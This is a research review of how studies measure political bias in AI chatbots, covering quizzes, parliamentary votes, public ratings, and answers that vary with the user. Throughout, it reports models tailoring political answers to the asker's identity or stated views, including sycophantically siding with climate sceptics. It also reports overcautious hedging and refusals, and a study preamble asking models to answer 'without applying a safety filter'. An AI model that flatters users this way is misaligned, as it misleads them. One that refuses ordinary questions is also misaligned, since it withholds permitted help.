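| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
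| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The running totals, added from the left, are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 for Democrats, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for Republicans, and 0, 1 and 1 for the model. The model's distance from Democrats is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.22, and its distance from Republicans is (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.40, so the item counts as closer to Democrats. If the model had chosen "oppose", the distances would have been 0.42 from Democrats and 0.27 from Republicans, and the item would have counted as closer to Republicans.

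Because Democrats disagree among themselves, no single answer can match them exactly, and the smallest distance from them this model can reach is 0.22. If the model moved further left, to "strongly favour", its distance from the Democrats would rise to 0.28.

### Changing who asks the question

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used this measure to check whether a model's score depends on who seems to be asking. They tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the models the 62 Compass statements, a 25-item political quiz from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, and 1,556 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Nearly all the survey questions came with answers that Democrats and Republicans gave between 2017 and 2021.

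First they asked every model every question without saying anything about the asker, which produced 9,858 responses. Then they asked each model the questions from both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties six times, once with no introduction and once with each of five different introductions. This brought the total to 30,990 responses.

When the questions had no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The lean was modest on the survey questions as a whole, where their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63%, but that share was 70% to 77% on the 500 most partisan questions. Törnberg and Schimmel then introduced the questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The share of partisan questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between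 14% and 43%, so all six were now closer to Republicans on most of them. Five of the six also crossed the centre of the Political Compass, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half. Changing "conservative Republican" to "progressive Democrat" raised the share from the original 70% to 77% to only 85% to 93%. Repeating the main comparison three more times gave nearly the same results.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy. They argue that the usual prompt already suggests that the asker wants left-leaning answers, so a progressive introduction changes little and a conservative one changes a lot. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had the models first state which answer the asker wanted to hear, then give their own. With no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. They named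 the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar professional, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

### Is the default lean itself sycophancy?

The models may have reacted unequally to the two introductions because of a ceiling effect, since models that already give the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data are consistent with this explanation. On the Wasserstein measure, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because a model that moves left past the typical Democrat is counted as moving away from Democrats.

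The shares of questions give a fairer comparison. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive introduction raised the share from about 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to the maximum. The conservative introduction lowered it to about 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero. Relative to the room available, the two introductions had roughly equal effects. The asymmetry is therefore poor evidence that models tailor their answers more to conservatives than to progressives, or that the default prompt already works like a progressive one. But the limit on how far the share could rise does not explain the main result, that one sentence about the asker reversed the models' apparent politics.

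Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which they interpret as a sign of accommodation. But if all six models end up in roughly the same place, those that start further left must move further, whatever the cause. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only six models.

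Another possibility is that the models took the introduction as an instruction to play a role. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably explains some of the shift. Two of their other introductions can't be read that way, because they only say where the asker works as a researcher. One names the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the other the Heritage Foundation, a conservative one. The answers still shifted in the same lopsided way, though by less, so role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

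There is weaker evidence that sycophancy explains the models' default lean. If models lean left because they tailor their answers to a presumed left-wing academic, the lean should shrink when somebody else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with the 30 most partisan questions. Presenting the asker as an "ordinary American answering a survey" moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.035 on the Wasserstein scale, and presenting a retiree moved them by 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. Presenting a student doing civics homework made no real difference. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle.

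The 75% figure also has a simpler explanation. A model asked what somebody wants to hear may just name the answer it would give anyway, and the models already sided with Democrats about that often on the 500 partisan questions. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced the answer. Their experiment is strong evidence that the score depends on who is asking, but only suggestive evidence that the lean would disappear without a presumed audience.

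Sycophancy can be a response to a user's political identity or to an opinion the user states. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items about policy disputes and asked them to comment. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. The models that shifted most in response to an opinion were not necessarily those that shifted most in response to a political type, and the two together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. An audit that varies only the user's party could therefore rate a model as steady even if a user with a firm opinion would shift its answers easily.

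### Wording, language and answer format

Repeating a quiz with the same prompt shows whether chance affects the score, but the prompt may be pushing every run in the same direction. Debevc and colleagues examined this with eight open-weight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language (from 14), instructions, preamble, answer labels and other features of the test, and ran the whole Political Compass under each combination. They also reversed the order of the answers and of their labels, because a program that always picked the first answer would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end regardless of the statements.

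The larger models still scored as left-libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers also affected the scores. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's economic coordinate averaged −2.73, so a typical change of language would shift it noticeably but not move it across the centre.

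Some changes had larger effects. In English-language tests where the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, one preamble told them to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It moved every version tested between 0.59 and 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. The models became more willing to agree with statements in general, including one that astrology is accurate. When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their scores were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they picked an option directly, although only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison. An auditor who uses a single prompt cannot tell which of these effects the score includes.

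A score near zero is also hard to interpret. The smallest Gemma model looked moderate, scoring close to the centre of the Compass, because its answers had little to do with the statements. Half of them pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answers would, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that which of two models scores further left can depend on the language of the test. They gave the Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left in every language, but GPT-3.5 went from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved further left, from −5.71 to −7.43. Switching from English to either of the other languages reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, though some of those pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with, so their order meant little.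 Fresh machine translations of the quiz reproduced most of the larger shifts, so poor translation was not the main cause.

Models may also recognise the type of question. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) studied how far political cues in a prompt could move models' answers to yes-or-no questions, then reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer. The results should have flipped if the models were responding to the content, but in most models they shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suspect that similar questions had appeared in the models' training data.

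### Votes instead of quizzes

Quiz writers choose which issues to include, and a few dozen statements can't cover everything governments decide. Parliamentary records avoid both problems. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), Chen, Burakowski and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed any persuasive preambles, told models to vote for or against each motion, and counted how often each model voted with each party.

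In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. Models built specifically for Norwegian and Spanish followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues then showed the models the same motions under different parties' names. Most models, especially GPT-4o mini, supported a motion less when it carried the name of a right-wing party. This is better evidence of slant than agreement alone, because the proposal itself did not change.

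Models leaned less to the left on Swiss referendums than on a questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As usual, the models generally agreed most with the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Eight models gave enough answers to use. They had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referendums.

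Barmettler suggests that models favour progressive principles but become cautious when a real proposal comes with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others, so a model that rejects more proposals will move towards the centre-right without changing its politics. Grok and Mistral's model fit this explanation well. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time. The contrast between principles and proposals is also less sharp than Barmettler's explanation implies, because one Smartvote question is about a fairly concrete policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

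Memory of the referendum results could also explain the move to the centre. The models' training data probably included news reports of many of these referendums, and GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result 97.9% of the time. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that were usually on the winning side, which in Switzerland tend to be centrist, though Barmettler argues that memory could not produce the move. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after the models' release and found no significant difference, but the two models with the best data had only eight later referendums each. Mistral's model, however, gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half the referendums, so it was not simply repeating results.

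The parliamentary and Swiss findings may not conflict as much as they seem. Chen and colleagues tested older, mostly small models, while Barmettler used leading ones from 2026. A parliamentary motion often just asks the government to act or expresses a view, so agreeing with one may be more like agreeing with a quiz statement than passing a law. A habit of saying yes or no could also affect both results. A model that tends to say "for" will agree with the parties that support the most motions, and one that tends to say "no" will agree with the parties that oppose the most changes. Counting agreements cannot separate such a habit from a political preference.

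### From quiz answers to causes and ordinary use

Most of these tests found that models lean left under default conditions, and in the larger models the lean usually survived changes of language and wording. The lean in their answers is real, but training text, raters, company policy or a guess about the asker could each have produced it. Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, found that models available only through their developers' services scored almost two points higher for cultural progressivism than open-weight models, and they suggest post-training as the reason. But the two groups also have different makers and probably differ in size and training data, so the gap alone can't show which difference is responsible.

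A quiz score also does not predict what users will read. Few people ask a chatbot to pick a letter from A to D, and Timoneda cites research in which models answered differently when they could write freely. Törnberg and Schimmel ran their tests without a system prompt, whereas a public chatbot normally has one. A quiz also has no good way to score a refusal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98% of Barmettler's short German referendum summaries, so Barmettler had to leave it out of the comparison with the parties. When given the full official text, with arguments from both sides, it declined only 13% of the time. For a citizen deciding how to vote, whether the chatbot answers at all may matter more than its position on the Political Compass.

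## Judging the answers models give to ordinary political questions

Researchers turned to free text because quiz answers are a poor guide to ordinary replies. Rozado, who had run some of the early quiz studies, suggested in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that bias is likely to take subtler forms in long answers. Multiple-choice questions also look like tests, and Chalkidis notes in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) that leading models can tell a test from a real request with some reliability. Their quiz answers may therefore differ from what a user would get.

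When a model answers a question about tariffs in its own words, there is no scoring key as there is for a quiz, so somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it leans politically. Researchers have given that job to members of the public, a journalist and other language models.

### Asking the public

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way the answers leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 judgements, or about 18 per person.

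*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times as large as that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents judged that answer left-leaning.

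The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and a Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both positions. Respondents found these answers less slanted and better, and said they would be more likely to use the model. The perceived lean fell most clearly among Republicans. Nobody had retrained the models, so they must already have been able to write the more balanced answers. But readers may have been responding partly to the cautious tone, since an answer can call an issue complex and still give good arguments for only one side.

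All 24 models date from May 2025 or earlier. The team repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Gemini again came out as neutral and the others as left-leaning, with Elon Musk's Grok leaning furthest left. Even Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models.

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every release, so companies use models as judges. Hall objects that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, and that a company's own model is a poor judge of its products. OpenAI's bias test has this weakness. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported the company's finding that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its predecessors. That is evidence of progress by OpenAI's own standard, but it does not show how slanted the public would still find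 the answers.

### Accurate answers that look slanted

A reader who has the facts wrong may think a correct answer is biased. If many respondents believed that vaccines cause autism, an accurate answer about vaccines would get a poor score for neutrality, and a company that trained its model on such scores would teach it to hedge. Gemini hedged excessively in February 2024, when a user asked whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and it replied that this was for each individual to decide.

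Hall accepts that how neutral an answer seems may not match how accurate it is. He and his colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions that depend mainly on values. Democrats also saw a left lean in the same answers, which offers some reassurance that Republicans were not merely mistaking facts for bias. Still, few political questions involve no facts. Whether executions deter murder is an empirical question, and an answer that called the evidence weak could be accurate and still seem one-sided to a supporter of the death penalty. The survey provides no way to distinguish that reaction from a complaint about real slant.

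In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they approved of an answer and compared approval on the two sides of each issue. They adapted 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own position on an issue and rated an answer about it. The researchers grouped people by their position on issues such as abortion or gun control, regardless of party.

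Let *s*₁ be the average approval an answer gets from one side and *s*₂ the approval it gets from the other. Stray and colleagues first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the answers that remain, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap,

|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Suppose a refusal gets 40% approval from both sides, a one-sided essay gets 85% from one side and 45% from the other, and a balanced answer gets 72% and 70%. The first step eliminates the refusal, even though it has no gap, because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The second step selects the balanced answer because its gap is 2 points and the essay's is 40.

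In the real data, the answers that most often came out as neutral were written by GPT-5.4 to a formula of one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. Except for Grok's, the models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, though the direction varied by issue. Answers to politically charged questions also had lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same subjects.

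Stray and colleagues found that people's approval of balanced answers was less than 10% below their approval of answers written entirely from their own side. Hall makes the stronger claim that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as the best. But people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers would be balanced and which one-sided, so their weaker claim is safer.

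Approval ratings are a poor guide to what an answer leaves out, because readers can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. The method also doesn't solve the problem of unwelcome facts. Stray and colleagues avoided that problem by asking about policies, such as a carbon tax, rather than about factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

### American and Swedish baselines

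In June 2026 the *Washington Post* repeated part of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's test with newer models and a different judge. The newspaper put the earlier study's questions to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter mark whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It supported single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in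 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

Chance does not explain these results. The *Post* asked every question five times, and the shares stayed about the same, though OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. The 30-word limit is a more serious concern. Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The limit did not force any model to be one-sided, since Gemini's answers fit two arguments into 30 words. But a model that leaves out one side when space is short might include both in an answer of ordinary length.

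The scoring has weaknesses too. An answer that mentions both sides counts as "both" even if it firmly recommends one of them. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, so it got credit for balance on a proposal that many conservatives would also reject. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. That objection hardly applies to the answers on the electoral college or single-payer health care, where the dispute is mostly about values.

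Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) reached a much milder verdict in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a Swedish study from the same summer. They collected texts from six models between 30 July and 12 August, shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, for a total of 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and the version of GPT that OpenAI offered for chat in May 2026.

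Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2, entirely for the proposal, to −2, entirely against it. For 97 of the proposals, Swedish voting guides had published every party's position on a similar scale. If *m*ᵢ is a model's average score on proposal *i* in the neutral wording and *p*ᵢ is a party's position, the distance between the model and the party is

*D* = (|*m*₁ − *p*₁| + |*m*₂ − *p*₂| + … + |*m*₉₇ − *p*₉₇|) / 97

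All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarised the result by saying that five models were near the middle of Swedish politics and Grok was the exception.

The *Post* and the Chalmers team both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. In the American test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the most left-leaning models. In the Swedish test, it was almost equally far from the Left Party (1.72) and the nationalist Sweden Democrats (1.75). Grok 4.3 gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones in the American test. In the Swedish test, it was as close to the conservative Moderates as to the Social Democrats, and furthest from the Left Party.

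Part of the explanation is where each country's parties stand. Sweden abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 1921, so arguing against it would hardly mark a Swede as left-wing, whereas most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades.

The two tests also differed in language, questions, length and scoring, so the baseline can't be the only reason for their different results. An American study by Röttger and colleagues, who designed the writing tasks that the Swedish team adapted, is a closer comparison. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models in that study were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

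The Swedish figures are weaker evidence of centrism than the press release suggests. The voting guides gave parties no neutral option, so every party position is 1 or 2 points from zero. A model that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party held its views least strongly. GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals. This largely explains its moderate distances from all eight parties, so those distances don't show that it agreed with the centre.

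Other models may look centrist because they argued for whatever proposal the request mentioned, and supporting both sides' proposals puts a model in the middle even if its positions aren't moderate. No model wrote mainly negative texts about any neutrally worded proposal. The models other than Grok scored an average of +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one.

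Chalkidis found a similar problem with fill-in-the-blank requests of this kind. When worded neutrally, they exaggerated a model's lean toward the phrase that filled the blank, compared with more natural requests written by a language model. People also found them less realistic, and models distinguished the two kinds of request more sharply than people did.

Differences between the models are more trustworthy, because all six received the same requests. Grok scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Its answers were also more favourable than the others' to deporting people for minor offences and to banning burqas in public. But even these differences are provisional, because Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the automatic scores against human ones.

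### Answers that change with the user

A model can give different people different answers, which the tests so far do not account for. Törnberg and Schimmel showed that quiz scores change with who appears to be asking, and prose answers change too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers ten models and ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In that study, loaded terms and assumptions in a question changed the political position of the answers, and when users stated their ideology, the answers moved towards it.

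In each of Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations, the user first made small talk that revealed a randomly assigned view on a topic. The user then asked about that topic directly, for example "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct reply. Besides abortion and the pizza question, the topics were Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the replies, and a human coder checked 700 of the classifications.

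Timoneda counted refusal as a separate result. Many audits give a refusal the middle score, which makes a model that refuses look moderate. For example, a system might refuse 85% of the time and otherwise give strongly anti-abortion answers, averaging 1 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Its score would be 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 1, or 4.4, which looks centrist even though the system never gave a centrist answer.

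The six systems, tested in July 2026, handled abortion very differently:

| System | Share of answers refused | Average position, lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no positions taken |

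GPT-5.5 told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and everyone else at most 5% of the time, so it treated the two sides unequally even though its answers were moderate. The averages for systems that refused most questions are based on few answers. Only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remained under worst-case assumptions about what the refused answers would have contained.

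Timoneda also counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides and endorsed neither. The *Post* counted that kind of answer as balanced, so the same answer could do well in the *Post*'s test and appear evasive in Timoneda's.

DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but only after it had replied to the user's opening remarks. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Timoneda had not planned this analysis in advance, but the figures suggest that an audit of the final answer alone would miss much of what the user read.

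On settled questions, most systems did not change their position to suit the user. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems averaged above 9.8 with both strong sceptics and strong believers, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Gemma took a position in only about half its answers to sceptics. Adapting to the user made Grok's answers less accurate. Its average was 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics, and it took the sceptics' side outright in roughly a quarter of its answers to them.

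### Changes between releases

Timoneda had saved abortion conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, which can be compared with those from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed twice. When it did, it agreed with whoever was asking, and its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took a position sooner. It still moved towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on how often they had pressed.

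With refusals scored as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary audit would have found little change. The comparison does not show whether xAI, which makes Grok, intended the change. The February conversations were also outside the study's registered plan, and only one model scored them for the comparison. Nobody can rerun the earlier half of the comparison because xAI no longer offers Grok 3. Saved answers are the only way to study such changes. MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT-led project to document what major AI systems say about elections.

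Newer models have received less attention. Vetto, a company that publishes its own evaluations, tested whether models, including Claude Fable 5, stayed neutral over conversations of 26 to 30 messages. One model played the user and four others judged the replies. Fable 5 passed 55% of the time, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%. Grok 4.3 came first with 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test, came last with 30%. A model that gives both sides in one short answer may not stay neutral when a user keeps arguing, though the ranking also depends on which models judged the replies.

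### Memory in people's own accounts

Scripted users state their politics just before they ask a question, and researchers usually query the models through a programming interface. Ordinary users have accounts with a history, and ChatGPT can draw on their earlier conversations, so a remark about a job or a church might affect an answer about a Senate race months later.

A Princeton team tested this from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

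Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the team had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

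If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points, and two answers with the same setting differed by 0.5, the effect of memory would be the difference, 0.1 points. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

This first figure measures how much the slant changed in either direction. The team also found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which by the same conversion is about 0.08 points on a scale six points long. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of this size would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A user would be very unlikely to notice it in a single reply.

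Some answers changed more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate, both with memory on. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed.

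The shift is far smaller than the one Timoneda found for GPT-5.5 on abortion. This is unsurprising because Timoneda's users had just spent several messages explaining their views, while a real account may contain little about politics. According to the project, a model can often still see the user's name and approximate location when memory is off, so the comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation.

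The project says its analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. Its participants were also limited to people in five states with competitive Senate races who were willing to give a research tool access to their ChatGPT accounts. The experiment is good evidence that memory can tilt political answers in ordinary accounts, but with only 160 volunteers over four days, it can't establish how large the tilt is for ChatGPT users in general.

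## Comparing models by company and country

If designers' views shape a chatbot's politics, chatbots whose designers have different politics should differ in matching ways. Gentzkow and Shapiro could test the same idea about newspaper owners using hundreds of newspapers. There are far fewer AI developers to compare, but they work in countries whose politics differ much more than those of American towns.

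### How 19 models described the same people

The best-known comparison is the study by Buyl and colleagues, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. It compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia, Israel and the Gulf. The researchers collected the models' answers in November and December 2024, so the results describe old models.

They chose their 3,991 people from Pantheon, a database of more than 88,000 notable people that draws on Wikipedia. Each person had to be born after 1850, be alive or have died after 1920, and have a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They included every activist, political scientist and diplomat who met these conditions. Politicians and soldiers also had to pass a low popularity threshold, and people in other occupations had to pass a higher one.

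The researchers then gave each model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in each of the six languages it supported. The request did not hint at a political test. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description, told it that "someone" had written the text, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral, or 0.5. The researchers also checked descriptions against Wikipedia to catch models that had confused one person with another.

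To link people to political positions, the researchers used 61 tags adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. For example, one tag marks support for the European Union (EU) and another marks opposition. GPT-4 assigned the tags based on each person's Wikipedia summary. A model that describes supporters of the EU more warmly than other models do counts as relatively favourable to the EU.

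A drawback of this method is that the same model writes and scores each description. If a Chinese model gives a dissident 0.25, it may have written a hostile description, or it may have written a bland one and judged it hostile. Buyl and colleagues accept that the score combines how the model writes with how it judges. One independent judge for all the descriptions would have separated these, but it would have had its own biases.

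### Language or country of origin

A single scale, from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between the models' scores. Both the language of the request and the origin of the model affected where a set of answers fell on that scale.

In English, French and Spanish, models' responses were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. In Russian, they were more critical of the West, and in Chinese, they were more favourable to China and harsher on its critics. In Arabic, they were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets.

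Comparing models by their makers' region gave similar results. Western models were the most favourable towards advocates of human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries were much less favourable towards them. This was the largest regional difference in the study, but the study included only two Arab models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia. Russian models were relatively favourable towards both supporters and critics of the United States, which is hard to explain by their makers' worldview.

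The starkest contrast came from comparing Chinese companies' models in Chinese with American companies' models in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. This comparison changes the maker and the language at the same time. If *s*(maker, language) is the average score for a person, the gap breaks down into two parts:

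*s*(US, English) − *s*(China, Chinese) = [*s*(US, English) − *s*(US, Chinese)] + [*s*(US, Chinese) − *s*(China, Chinese)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the language while keeping the American models, and the second is the effect of changing the maker while keeping the language. Suppose American models gave an activist 0.80 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, while Chinese models gave the same activist 0.40 in Chinese. Of the total gap of 0.40, 0.15 would come from the language and 0.25 from the maker.

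The regional averages have the same problem, because the Russian models answered only in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages. The published paper acknowledges that region and language are "closely intertwined" and that separating them is difficult when companies disclose so little. Even any difference due to the company would reflect more than its staff's opinions, because a Chinese company collects different text, serves different customers and obeys different laws. State media may also have shaped much of the Chinese text that any developer can collect.

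A model's creator is not always clear, either. Silma's developer built its model on Google's Gemma, and the Russian developer Vikhr built its model on one from the French company Mistral. Each model therefore reflects the work of two companies in two countries.

### Differences within the United States and China

Buyl and colleagues avoided the language problem by comparing American models with each other only in English, and Chinese models with each other only in Chinese. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American group. Gemini was more favourable than the other American models to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability. Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance.

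This seems to support the paper's title, since xAI's owner, Elon Musk, is on the political right. However, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. Even if Musk's beliefs explained Grok's scores, they would not explain the similar scores of models from two companies he did not control.

Later tests also reversed the order. Gemini was at the progressive end in late 2024, but in the late-summer 2025 survey that *AI's Political Architecture* describes, Americans judged it neutral and placed Grok furthest left. The tests measured different things, one scoring warmth towards people and the other arguments about policy, and the companies had released new models in between. Musk had not moved to the left over that period, so an owner's politics is a poor explanation for a ranking that depends so heavily on the test and the model version.

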